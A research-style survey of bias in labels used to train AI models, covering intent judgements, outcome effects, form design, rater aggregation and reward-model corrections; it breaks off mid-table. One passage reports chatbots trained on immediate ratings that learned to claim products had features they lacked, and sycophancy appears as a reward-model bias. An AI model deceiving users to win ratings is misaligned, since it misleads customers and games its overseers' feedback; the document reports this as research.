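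Social stereotypes appear even earlier. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 checkpoints and found that models acquire them early in pretraining. OLMo 2 1B did so mostly within the first 7% of pretraining, and later stages, including preference training, changed the overall level of stereotyping little.

Their method may partly explain why they found so much bias before fine-tuning. They compared the probabilities a model gives to two sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and another calling them diligent, so the model didn't have to answer a question. When they tried multiple-choice questions, early checkpoints often failed to give a valid answer.

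### An experiment that would settle the question

No published study appears to have varied the labels on matched pairs and then measured the intent gap. Bhatia and colleagues come closest by reversing the preference labels while keeping the prompts and answers the same, but they studied political stances.

A researcher could adapt their design by starting with one base model and adding, say, 2,000 matched pairs of stories to ordinary training data. In the asymmetric version, the labels follow people's usual answers. Using the figures from Knobe's chairman story, 82% of harmful side effects and 23% of helpful ones would be labeled "intentional". In the symmetric version, 52.5% of each would be. The total number of "intentional" labels is the same in both versions, so a general readiness to see intent cannot explain any difference between the resulting models in the gap between harmful and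 helpful cases. In the preference data, both versions contain the same two responses to each prompt and differ only in which one is marked as preferred.

Measuring what happens without these labels requires a third version, which replaces the matched pairs with stories whose side effects are neither good nor bad, so that the model still gets the same practice in answering questions about intent. If the asymmetric labels produce a larger gap than the third version, biased labels can create or strengthen the asymmetry. If the symmetric labels produce a smaller gap, balanced labels can reduce the asymmetry, even if it came from pretraining. If all three versions produce the same gap, the labels make no difference.

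The researcher measures the gap after instruction tuning, then trains one copy of each resulting model on the symmetric preference data and another on the asymmetric data. This separates the effect of the preference labels from any gap already present. The test stories should differ from the training stories, and the test should again include control questions.

Several seeds are necessary because one run could produce a large or small gap by chance. If the gap varies between seeds with a standard deviation of s, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two versions, each version needs about

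2 × (2.8 × s / d)²

seeds. For example, if s is 0.5 points on the 0-to-10 scale, detecting a difference of one point takes about four seeds per version, and detecting half a point takes about 16. The formula is slightly optimistic for such small numbers, and s is a guess until someone measures it.

With four seeds, the three versions would require 12 rounds of instruction tuning, and the preference training would add 24 more rounds. Itzhak and colleagues also ran 12 rounds of instruction tuning, each of which took five days for OLMo or ten for T5 on four graphics processors. The researcher should also repeat the experiment with far fewer than 2,000 matched pairs, because ordinary datasets contain only a small number of such labels, which may have no visible effect even if a large number can change a model.

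## Writing questions and guidelines that reduce the bias

Developers can try to keep the asymmetries out of new labels by changing what raters read and the questions they answer. Even modest changes to a question can alter the labels and the models trained on them.

The clearest demonstration is still an experiment in *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wrote a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum. Each rule banned three features. The pet code, for example, excluded dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. For each rule, the researchers collected 2,000 photos or comments, and 20 Mechanical Turk workers labelled every item under each of two conditions. In one condition, workers said whether each feature was present without seeing the rule, and the researchers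 counted a violation if a worker reported any feature. In the other, workers read the rule, said whether the item broke it and ticked the features that justified their answer.

Logically, the two methods should give the same result, but a larger share of workers gave answers that amounted to a violation when they only reported features. The difference was about 10 percentage points for clothes and comments, and about 20 for meals and dogs.

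The counting method may explain part of this. A worker who wrongly ticks an absent feature 5% of the time will report at least one of three absent features 14% of the time. But workers who judged the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often, so counting can't be the whole explanation. A lack of context can't be either, because a difference remained when the researchers told the first group what the clothes or meals were for. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone. Balagopalan told Zewe, in *Study*, that judgements about rules are generally more lenient.

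The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct judgements of whether the rule was broken. Classifiers trained on the feature labels were less accurate and predicted too many violations. The loss of accuracy was as large as that from adding 20–40% label noise or removing 50–95% of the data.

Balagopalan and colleagues deliberately left out features that depended on what someone intended, so their experiment is evidence about intent only by analogy. If the analogy holds, raters asked whether comments were meant to offend will flag more of them than raters asked whether the comments break a rule against deliberate insults.

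The layout of a form matters too. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 raters to five versions of a task to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language.

| Layout | Offensive | Hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offence first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
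| All tweets for hate, then all for offence | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offence, then all for hate | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Models trained on these labels also differed. When predicting offensive language, the model trained on the one-screen labels agreed less with the other four models (0.68 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement) than those four did with one another (0.86 to 0.90). Kern and colleagues suspect that one screen is the most common layout in practice because it takes the fewest clicks.

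Many developers now use language models as raters, and these seem to be more sensitive to design than people are. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave the same tweets to seven models in 12 designs, which varied the order of the questions, the number of tweets per prompt and whether the model had to state its confidence. The share of tweets given a label had a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points across designs, compared with about 3 for people, though the comparison is rough because people and models did not see the same designs. When a model repeated the task under the same design, its median agreement with itself was 0.91, but this fell to 0.76 when the design changed. So stable answers to a question don't show that its wording is harmless.

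### Raters' own views or one rule

A developer has to decide whose standard the raters should apply before wording the questions and guidelines. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of guidelines. Descriptive guidelines invite raters to give their own views, while prescriptive guidelines tell them to apply one stated view, whether or not they share it.

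Like a detailed survey, descriptive labels show which items divide people, and a model can learn the whole spread of opinion from them. But a developer needs many raters from the right population and can't easily tell a difference of opinion from a mistake when two raters disagree. Prescriptive labels suit a company that has a written policy and wants a model to enforce it. Disagreement then means that a rater has made a mistake or that the guidelines are unclear, and outsiders can read the policy and object to it. But someone has to write guidelines that cover unforeseen cases, train raters to use them and choose whose view the raters will express. Röttger and colleagues think that most datasets fall between the two and serve neither purpose well.

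For labels about intent, descriptive guidelines suit a dataset meant to record what people say, and prescriptive guidelines suit one meant to follow a legal or company definition. A developer who wants the judgements people would make on reflection needs another approach, such as giving raters a chance to compare cases.

Röttger and colleagues tested the effect of guidelines by randomly dividing 60 people into three groups and having each group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.20 in the group that gave their personal views, 0.15 in the group given only a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 in the group given detailed guidelines. A one-line definition of "intentional" may therefore do little to increase agreement.

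Raters can agree with each other and still be biased. In the German survey, two people chosen at random would agree about 83% of the time on whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and 86% of the time on whether he helped it intentionally. A developer who looked only at agreement would be pleased with these labels, despite the 83-point gap between the share of people who called the harm intentional and the share who called the help intentional. A developer can test a guideline about intent by checking whether it changes that gap in the way they want.

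### Hiding the outcome

If a label should record how good a decision was, the simplest way to prevent the outcome effect is to leave the outcome out of what raters read.

Methods that rely on raters' self-control have a poor record. The outcome effect appeared even among people who said that outcomes should not count. Expertise does not prevent the bias either. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports that knowing the outcome also biased judges' assessments of negligence. Kneer and Skoczeń found in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* that explaining hindsight bias to people failed to reduce it.

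Hiding other irrelevant information also reduces bias, and may matter more when the rater is a model. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and 13 language models judged literary passages that were correctly labelled as written by a human or an AI, falsely labelled, or unlabelled. Both groups favoured passages labelled as human-written, people by 13.7 percentage points and the models by 34.3.

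*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a serious reason not to always hide outcomes from raters. The study trained shopping chatbots that could see a table of product features hidden from the customer. Chatbots rated right after the conversation learned to claim that products had features they lacked, such as an 8K screen, while those rated after the rater saw a simulated result of the purchase learned to be more truthful. A language model played the rater during training, but 200 people then tried the finished chatbots. Right after the conversation, they were about equally satisfied with both (3.74 and 3.69 out of 5). Once they learned whether the product met their needs, satisfaction with the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell to 2.65, while the other scored 3.71. Regret rates were 64% for the first and 23% for the second.

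The outcome helped in these experiments because it exposed a false statement rather than bad luck. The chatbot had the right information and misreported it. A rater with access to the product table could have noticed this without knowing how the purchase turned out, although Liang and colleagues did not test that. It seems best to hide the ending but show raters everything the assistant could see when it answered. Someone has to collect that information and remove hints of the ending from the rest of the record. If the information no longer exists, outcomes may be the only check on honesty, and the developer should use many cases so that good and bad luck roughly cancel out.

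### When raters know the outcome

Hiding the outcome from raters is sometimes impossible. *Debiasing Evaluations That are Biased by Evaluations* (2020) gives the example of a student who already knows her own grade when she rates a teacher. Similarly, a user who rates an assistant's advice may already have followed it and seen the result.

Kneer and Skoczeń compared several ways of reducing the effect in ten experiments with 2,043 people. In one story, a strawberry farmer spends money meant for flood barriers on her workers' kitchens. Either the river stays low, or a flood kills a worker and his two children. In the other, a man tests a repaired car by speeding through a junction on a usually deserted road. He either meets nobody or injures another driver. The table shows the effect of the bad ending on blame and punishment, in Cohen's *d*.

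| What participants saw or did | Blame, flood | Blame, car | Punishment, flood | Punishment, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ending, no remedy | 0.70 | 0.52 | 1.18 | 1.45 |
| Estimated the risk before learning the ending | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Read both possible endings, then learned which happened | 0.48 | not significant | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Read an expert's estimate of the risk | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 1.12 |
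| Judged both cases side by side | 0.49 | below 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Three of the four methods reliably reduced the effect on blame, but estimating the risk in advance did not. In the flood story, the expert said that the chance of a flood that year had been 5%. Over half of the participants still put it higher, so a rating form should probably state the risk right beside the question. None of the methods removed the effect on punishment, which many people endorse on reflection.

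All of these participants were answering a psychology questionnaire, and most judged a single story. It is unknown whether the remedies would still work for raters who judge several hundred items in a working day. Stating the risk is the easiest remedy to try because it adds only one sentence, but someone has to know the true figure, since a made-up one would just replace the rater's error with the developer's.

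Showing people both versions of a case also leads most of them to blame the two about equally, as Kneer and Machery found, and a developer could try the same method on the side-effect effect. But it doubles the reading, requires a second version of every item, and means the labels no longer show how people judge a case alone. For most projects, side-by-side cases are more practical as training for new raters or as a check on a small sample than as the standard form.

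### Separate questions

A rater who has only "intentional" and "not intentional" to choose from may use the first to say that someone knew what would happen and deserves blame. Separate questions give her somewhere else to put those opinions. For the user who wants to drain his pond, a form could ask:

- Does he know that the frogs will die?
- Does he want them to die?
- Is he draining the pond in order to kill them?
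- How much blame, if any, would he deserve for their deaths?

A shorter form can combine the first three questions into one about the frogs' deaths, with the answers "he is aiming at this", "he knows it will happen but is not aiming at it", "he does not know" and "cannot tell". The first two answers let raters choose between "intentionally" and "knowingly". Guglielmo and Malle's results support offering that choice, but the ranking task by Sytsma and colleagues and the Polish answers about "knowingly" give reason to doubt that it would remove the asymmetry.

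These results all come from psychology experiments. The closest test on working raters concerned helpfulness and safety rather than blame and intent. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters compared pairs of answers and agreed 61.65% of the time when they made one overall choice. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% and 66.53%. The improvement is modest, given that two raters choosing at random would agree half the time. *Safe RLHF* also reports that a model trained on separate labels performed better than one trained on single choices, but the two models used different training methods, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

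Separate questions take more time. They can also produce harsher labels than the same raters would give if asked directly for a verdict, as the experiment with the dress code and the dogs showed. This could happen if a developer defines a malicious request as one in which the user knows about a harm and wants it, then computes the label from the raters' answers on those two points. Balagopalan and colleagues regard it as an open question whether people should settle the facts first or reach a verdict and then justify it. If the model has to reproduce human verdicts, the form should also ask for the verdict. If the model has to apply a definition mechanically, the computed label may be right, but the developer should still compare it with the raters' direct verdicts on a sample.

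### Definitions, examples and reasons

Prescriptive guidelines need a definition that settles the hard cases. One possible definition is that a person brings about a result intentionally if it was his goal or his means to that goal, and that knowing it would happen is not enough. Examples can then show raters that the goodness of the result is irrelevant:

| | The joke hurts a colleague | The joke cheers a colleague up |
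|---|---|---|
| He told it for that purpose | Intentional | Intentional |
| He told it to amuse his friends, knowing it would have this effect | Not intentional | Not intentional |

The hate speech experiment suggests that detailed guidelines can get people to apply a shared standard, but it did not involve intent. Professional judges, who work with legal definitions, still saw worse side effects as more intentional. A definition of intent also departs from ordinary usage, so a model trained on labels based on it may sound odd to users who would say that the first joker hurt his colleague on purpose.

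Developers can also require raters to give a reason for each label. A rater who has to copy the sentence that shows what someone intended may notice that the text has no such sentence. It is unclear whether this reduces bias. In the experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues, everyone who judged whether a rule was broken also had to justify the judgement. Having to do so may have contributed to their leniency, but the design cannot separate this effect from that of the rule.

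AIMS, a newer dataset introduced in *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026), goes further and makes the user's intent part of the label. Raters read a request to a chatbot, wrote one sentence about what the user was trying to do, and then rated how harmful the request was. The dataset has 1,724 labels for 1,275 requests, which the researchers chose because an earlier classifier was unsure about them. Raters agreed moderately on whether a request was harmful (a kappa of 0.55), and their labels matched those of the source dataset for 72% of the requests.

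Safety classifiers that learned to state the intent before the verdict did better than classifiers that learned only the verdict. This is good evidence that written intents help a model, but not that writing them made the raters fairer, because no group labelled the same requests without writing an intent first. A rater prone to the side-effect effect could write that the man with the pond wants to kill frogs, and the classifier would learn the bias from both the written intent and the label. The instructions should therefore ask raters to state the user's goal in one sentence and any side effects the user expects in another.

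### A question rewritten

The following invented example combines several of these remedies. A user asks an assistant whether to drive or take the train to a job interview. The assistant finds that 19 out of 20 trains on the line arrive within ten minutes of the scheduled time, while roadworks often delay drivers by an hour. It recommends a train that should arrive 40 minutes early, and does not mention any risk of delay. A signal fault then stops the train for two hours. A poor form might ask:

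"The assistant's advice made the user miss her interview. How careless was it, from 1 (slightly) to 5 (extremely)?"

This question reveals the outcome, presents the advice as its cause, leaves out what the assistant knew, and gives the rater no way to say that the assistant wasn't careless at all. A better form has two stages, and the rater cannot return to the first after starting the second.

| Stage | Question | Answers |
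|---|---|---|
| Before the ending | What did the assistant know about the risk of delay? Copy the relevant line. | Text, or "nothing in the record" |
| Before the ending | Did it tell the user about this risk? | Yes, no |
| Before the ending | Given what it knew, how good was its advice? | −3 (very poor) to 3 (very good) |
| After the ending | Does the ending reveal anything the assistant should have checked but did not? | No, or yes with an explanation |
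| After the ending | How much blame does the assistant deserve for the missed interview? | 0 (none) to 10 (full) |

The developer would train the assistant on the third answer. For preference data, raters could instead choose the better of two recommendations at the same point. The assistant was at fault for not mentioning a one-in-twenty risk, and a rater will mark this fault under the second question whether or not the train arrives on time. Unlike a form about a person's conduct, this one has no question about intent, because the record gives raters little basis for judging what the assistant wanted.

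The optional second stage is useful if the ending could expose an error that the record does not show, such as a timetable the assistant misread. It can also be used to measure how much the outcome still affects blame. For this test, half of the raters read that the train arrived on time, and the last question asks them about the advice rather than the missed interview. The difference in blame between the two groups is the remaining outcome effect.

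Five questions take longer than one, so a developer may want to use all five on a sample and only the third on the rest. Raters who answer only the third question still don't see the ending and are still asked to judge by what the assistant knew.

### How guidelines fail

Raters may not apply guidelines as written. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares human labels with written criteria and finds cases where raters seem to have added a rule. One criterion asked only whether a response was understandable, regardless of whether it was "otherwise well-formed", yet raters also failed responses that contradicted themselves. A model that applied the criterion as written passed 90.3% of responses, while the raters passed 68.1%. This evidence is only suggestive, because the raters may have worked from slightly different wording and the model may have been too lenient. Models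 matched the labels much better on a criterion about something visible, the amount of detail in a response. Similarly, "Did he mention the risk?" is easier to apply as written than "Was he responsible?"

Longer guidelines take raters more time to learn and consult, and some cases will still fall outside them. Röttger and colleagues also point to work on hate speech in which targeted instructions reduced racial bias in the labels but didn't eliminate it. A developer should expect a similar partial reduction in bias about blame.

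Raters may also copy the examples too closely. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 datasets whose questions workers had written after reading samples. On average, 73% of a dataset's samples shared an obvious pattern of words, and about 61% of the workers' questions repeated it. In one dataset the pattern became more common, rising from 36% of the samples to nearly 60% of the questions. The pattern was much rarer when the researchers collected questions for two of the datasets without showing any samples.

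These workers wrote text rather than judging it, so the finding applies most directly to instruction data. If every sample story about an intentional act ends in harm, writers will probably produce more stories like it, and a model could learn that harm is a sign of intent. Raters who choose labels might learn the same association. The four jokes in the table above avoid this because each label appears equally often with good and bad effects. Parmar and colleagues recommend using many varied examples, showing each worker a different random selection, and checking the data for copied patterns during collection.

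Guidelines can also carry their writer's bias. Under the guidelines for *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), raters were to give a plain refusal 0 for harmlessness unless it included a useful suggestion or an attempt to reduce harm, and to reserve the top scores for detailed explanations. There are reasons for this policy, but a short refusal can be perfectly harmless. Raters who followed the instruction would agree with one another, but they would be recording the writer's preference for explanations as harmlessness.

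The same can happen with intent. A writer who shares the side-effect effect might define an intentional result as one that a person "knew about and failed to prevent", which sounds neutral but will bring harmful cases to mind. Swapping good and bad effects in every rule and example can show whether the guideline gives the same answer for both. Someone other than the writer should do this, since the writer is likely to find her own examples natural.

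A pilot can catch failures that nobody foresaw. The developer randomly assigns raters to the old or new wording, has each rater judge one version of a matched story, and compares the intent gaps under the two wordings. If the old wording produces the German gap of 83 points and the new one halves it, about 26 raters per version under each wording, or roughly 100 in all, would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. The pilot should also include cases in which someone clearly intends harm, because a guideline that makes raters call nothing intentional would also close the gap.

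## Combining ratings and correcting labels after collection

Developers often collect several labels for each item and combine them so that mistakes cancel out. This works when raters make different mistakes, but it can strengthen a bias that they share. Suppose each rater has a 60% chance of choosing the biased answer to a question about intent. Five raters who answer independently produce a biased majority if at least three of them choose that answer, which happens with probability

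10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68.

The table compares these raters with others who have no shared bias but make random slips 40% of the time.

| Raters per item | Biased majority (each rater 60% likely to choose the biased answer) | Wrong majority (each rater 40% likely to slip) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Adding raters makes the majority vote a more reliable measure of what most raters would say, whether or not they would be right. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reviews proofs that the error rate falls exponentially as the number of independent raters grows. For majority voting, this holds only if raters are right more often than wrong.

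Voting can also widen an intent gap. In the German survey, 90.5% of people called the chairman's harm intentional and 7.5% called his help intentional. If the majority answer of five such people set each label, the harm would be labeled intentional 99.3% of the time and the help 0.4% of the time. Voting alone would widen the gap from 83 points to 99.

If raters prefer the biased response to the alternative by 60 to 40, its fitted reward advantage is 0.41. If the developer trains on the majority choice of five raters instead of their individual choices, the advantage rises to 0.77, and with 25 raters it rises to 1.70. Reward training then amplifies the larger advantage. Developers who have several labels per pair should therefore train on all of them, unless they have good reason to think the majority is right.

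### When agreement is weak evidence

Many projects check a label by asking a second person or a language model to review it. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, describe how this can fail in preference data. A rater may choose the longer of two responses because they prefer long responses, and two reviewers with the same preference may approve the choice. A system that treats the approvals as independent evidence becomes more confident in the label, even though the same bias explains all three judgements. Yang and colleagues prove that if a shared bias persists, such a system can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label.

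Suppose reviewers approve 90% of correct labels, and the system uses 30% as their approval rate for wrong ones. Each approval then triples the system's odds that the label is correct. After five approvals, the system gives a label that started at even odds a 99.6% chance of being correct. But if the bias leads reviewers to approve 90% of wrong labels too, the five approvals provide no evidence that the label is correct.

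Yang and colleagues propose tracking two possibilities together, that the label is correct and that a shared bias is supporting it. Their system then accepts the label, asks for another review, collects a fresh label or sends the item to an arbitrator. In simulations where bias made repeated reviews unreliable, this reduced the combined loss from checking and errors by an average of 4.65%, compared with tracking the two possibilities separately. The reduction is modest, and the developer has to specify how strongly the bias affects each kind of check. For judgements of intent, the developer could estimate this by testing with matched pairs. A reviewer who sees both versions of a story, or who has to say what the person was aiming at, might also provide a more informative check than another reviewer who repeats the original task.

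Language models make especially similar mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then n judges provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

independent ones. On the main dataset φ was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 1/0.39, or 2.6. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, when independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

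By a rougher estimate, ten people's labels were worth four to six independent votes. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so a mistake that most people made would count as the right answer. The estimate therefore does not show that people have less shared bias.

### Weighting raters by estimated reliability

Majority voting gives a careful rater no more influence than a careless one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the right answers. They had medical records in mind, but theirs became one of the most influential methods for combining labels. It usually starts with provisional labels, such as the majority answers, and then repeats two steps:

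1. Compare each rater's answers with the provisional labels, and estimate how often she gives each answer when the true label is "intentional" and when it is "not intentional".
2. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each label for every item.

As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets it out, the second step makes the probability that an item's true label is k proportional to

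(overall share of label k) × (the product, over raters, of the chance that each would give her answer if k were true).

Dawid and Skene's method works well when raters differ in their errors. Ibrahim and colleagues report that on three datasets labelled by Mechanical Turk workers, it had error rates of 30.0%, 12.0% and 7.3%, compared with 34.9%, 21.3% and 10.3% for majority voting. In a simulation with three raters per item, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that the method's advantage was largest when raters' error rates depended on the true label. In that case, it recovered 88.1% of the labels, compared with 79.4% for majority voting.

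When most raters share a bias, the weighting can favor them over the one rater who is right. Suppose five raters label 50 harmful side effects and 50 matched helpful ones. Under the labeling rule, an effect is intentional only if the person was aiming at it, so the correct label for all 100 is "not intentional". Four raters call 90% of the harmful effects and 10% of the helpful ones intentional. The fifth follows the rule but mistakenly calls 5% of each kind intentional.

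Dawid and Skene's method starts from the majority's labels, which call most of the harmful effects intentional. The four biased raters therefore seem reliable, because each is nine times as likely to say "intentional" when the provisional label is "intentional" as when it is not. The fifth rater, who is careful, gives almost the same answer whatever the provisional label is, so the method gives her answers no weight, as it would for someone who ticks one box without reading. If three biased raters call a harmful effect intentional while the fourth and the careful rater disagree, a simple vote is close, at three to two, but Dawid and Skene's method gives the wrong label, "intentional", a probability of about 99%.

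The method assumes that raters' mistakes are independent once the true label is known, but a shared bias violates this assumption. The answers alone also don't determine which label belongs to which group of items. Ibrahim and colleagues note that users therefore have to add an assumption, such as that each rater is mostly right. With Kohli's nine models, the method did slightly worse than majority voting on the main dataset (70.7% against 72.0%).

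Ibrahim and colleagues describe an extension that sorts raters into groups whose answers are correlated, then combines the groups' answers. In simulations with several groups, it was more accurate than methods that ignored the grouping. In an audit of intent, the method might separate raters who show the side-effect effect from those who do not. It could not identify which group was applying the right standard, and it would not help if all the raters belonged to the same group.

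### Keeping the disagreement

A developer can train a model to predict the whole distribution of labels for each item instead of a single label, for example that 60% of raters will call an act intentional. This keeps the shared bias at 60%, whereas voting would increase it to 68% or 85%. That is the correct result if the dataset is meant to record what people say. If the labels should follow a rule, the distribution is still wrong, but it preserves minority answers that a later correction can use.

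A distribution of labels does not show who disagrees. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each individual rater would label a new comment. The user specifies a jury, such as six men and six women. The system then draws raters who fit that description, predicts their labels and combines them. It repeats the draw many times and reports the median jury's decision.

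"Jury Learning" (Gordon et al., 2022) tested a model that predicts how each rater would label a comment, using 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five of 17,280 people. On a scale from 0 to 4, its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that makes the same prediction for every rater. Eighteen moderators of online communities then designed juries by choosing the mix of raters whose predicted ratings would decide each classification. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the juries implied by the dataset, and they changed 14% of the classifications.

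Choosing a jury can reduce an asymmetry only if some raters have less of it. For intent, the developer could choose jurors by their answers to matched pairs rather than by demographic group, since group differences are a poor guide to how an individual judges. Suitable jurors may be rare. The German percentages imply that at most 17% of people would have given the same answer about both chairman stories, so a developer would have to test about 70 people or more to find twelve. Each juror must also have labelled enough items for the model to learn how she labels, and the dataset must record who gave each label.

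Reweighting is a simpler way to change how much each group's labels count. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) recommends identifying which rater characteristics affect labels, recording them for each rater, and comparing the pool with a census or a good survey. The developer then gives more weight to under-represented groups, for instance by duplicating their labels. In the paper's experiments, models of offensive language did worse when the pool of raters was unrepresentative, and reweighting improved their calibration without any new labels.

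Weighting ratings to match the population can make an asymmetry larger. In the German survey, the intent gap was about 20 points smaller among first-generation immigrants than among natives. Suppose a rater pool is half immigrants, with a gap of 63 points, and half natives, with a gap of 83, so the average gap is 73. If immigrants make up only a fifth of the population, correct weighting raises the average to 79. The weighted labels better reflect what the public would say, but they are further from a rule that requires no gap.

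### Fixing some answers by rule

Combining labels cannot reveal an error that most raters share, so the developer needs some correct labels from another source. The developer can, for example, mix in matched pairs whose correct labels follow from a written rule. These anchors show how each rater departs from the rule, which helps the developer reinterpret that rater's other labels. Ibrahim and colleagues note that even a few known labels can improve estimates of raters' error rates.

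Anchors would reverse the result for the five raters above. Suppose the developer adds stories in which someone causes harm as a known side effect, and others in which someone wants to cause it. The four biased raters call 90% of the side effects and 98% of the wanted harms intentional, so when one of them says "intentional", the odds that the harm was wanted rise by a factor of only 0.98/0.90, or 1.09. The careful rater says "intentional" for 5% of the side effects and 95% of the wanted harms, so when she says "not intentional", the odds fall by a factor of 19. If the odds start even for a new harmful story, and she says "not intentional" while the other four say "intentional", the probability that the harm was wanted is 7%.

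The developer has to estimate these rates separately for good and bad outcomes, because a single error rate for each rater would mix her accurate labels for helpful side effects with her inaccurate ones for harmful side effects. About 20 anchors of each type are enough to tell a rater who says "intentional" 90% of the time from one who says it 5% of the time, but not to measure small differences. If all five raters were biased, the developer would learn from the anchors that their labels contain almost no information about what the person wanted, and would need a different question or a different rater to recover the right label.

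### Subtracting the bias from the reward

A developer who cannot correct individual labels may still be able to correct the reward model trained on them. If a regression shows that a bad outcome adds b to the appeal of a response that assigns intent, the developer can use

corrected reward = fitted reward − b × (1 if the outcome is bad and the response assigns intent, otherwise 0).

Subtracting b from the reward removes the bias but keeps everything else raters valued, such as clarity and accuracy. Like the deduction Shapira and colleagues derived, it depends on reliable detection, here of bad outcomes and of responses that assign intent. It also assumes the bias is the same size in every story. If raters overstate intent only for side effects, subtracting b everywhere would penalise a model for correctly saying that a poisoner meant to kill.

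A small error in b can have a large effect on the trained model. Suppose the true bias is 0.4 and the developer subtracts 0.3. With a training penalty β of 0.1, the remaining 0.1 shifts a model from an even split to 73/27. Keeping the split within 60/40 requires an estimate accurate to about 0.04, which takes nearly 10,000 relevant preference pairs. Few datasets will contain that many. A stronger penalty makes the correction less sensitive to such errors, but the model also learns less from the rest of the data.

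### Adding counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected reward models by adding training pairs designed to make the models favor certain features less. They had first found, using matched responses, that reward models favored some features, such as jargon, more than people did. Across five features, the average correlation between a feature's presence and the response chosen was 0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people. To find out why, they counted how often, in 2,500 training pairs, each feature appeared in the chosen response, the rejected one, both or neither. The pairs in which only one response had the feature showed whether raters tended to choose the response with it or the one without it.

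To correct the models, the researchers took pairs in which neither response had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected one. The chosen response was unchanged and remained the preferred one. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs for each feature and trained the reward models further on them. For two features they also added ordinary examples to keep the new data from being too unusual. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

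| Feature | Change in how often models preferred the feature | Change in disagreement with most people |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

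Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The drop is clear only for jargon and vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases in disagreement for lists and sycophancy to overcorrection, since the models were not originally more biased toward these features than people were. Both increases could also be due to chance.

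The same diagnosis applies easily to intent. In the invented counts used earlier for the regression, raters chose the response that assigned intent in 120 of 200 pairs after bad outcomes and in 70 of 200 after good ones. A developer who was sure that bias caused the whole difference could add 143 bad-outcome pairs in which that response loses, lowering its share after bad outcomes from 60% to 35%.

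However, copying the recipe exactly would be a mistake, because answers seldom need jargon, but "he did it on purpose" is sometimes true. A model that saw this claim only in rejected responses could learn to deny intent even when someone plainly wanted to cause harm. The new pairs should therefore include both people who wanted the result and people who only foresaw it, with good and bad results for each. The response that assigns intent should be preferred when the person wanted the result and rejected when he did not. A model can then predict the preferred response from the person's aim but not from the outcome.

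### Giving suspect labels less weight

Horter and colleagues left the labels unchanged but reduced the influence of those that looked biased. Their version of the Bradley-Terry formula multiplies the difference between two rewards by a weight w:

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w(r(A) − r(B)))).

Ordinary training uses the same weight for every choice, which assumes that all choices are equally reliable. Horter and colleagues had a language model estimate the probability D that a particular choice reflected a cognitive bias, and then set

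w = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D))).

The threshold θ is the value of D at which the weight is one-half, and k controls how sharply the weight falls as D passes θ. On their larger dataset, θ was 0.40 and k was 30. A choice with a 30% estimated chance of bias had a weight of 0.95, while one with a 50% chance had a weight of 0.05, so it hardly affected the reward model.

The dataset had 29,000 questions, each with a biased and an unbiased answer. The researchers used simulated labels to compare ordinary training with the new weighting. The table shows how often each model gave the unbiased answer on 2,900 new questions.

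| Biased to unbiased labels | Ordinary training | With down-weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
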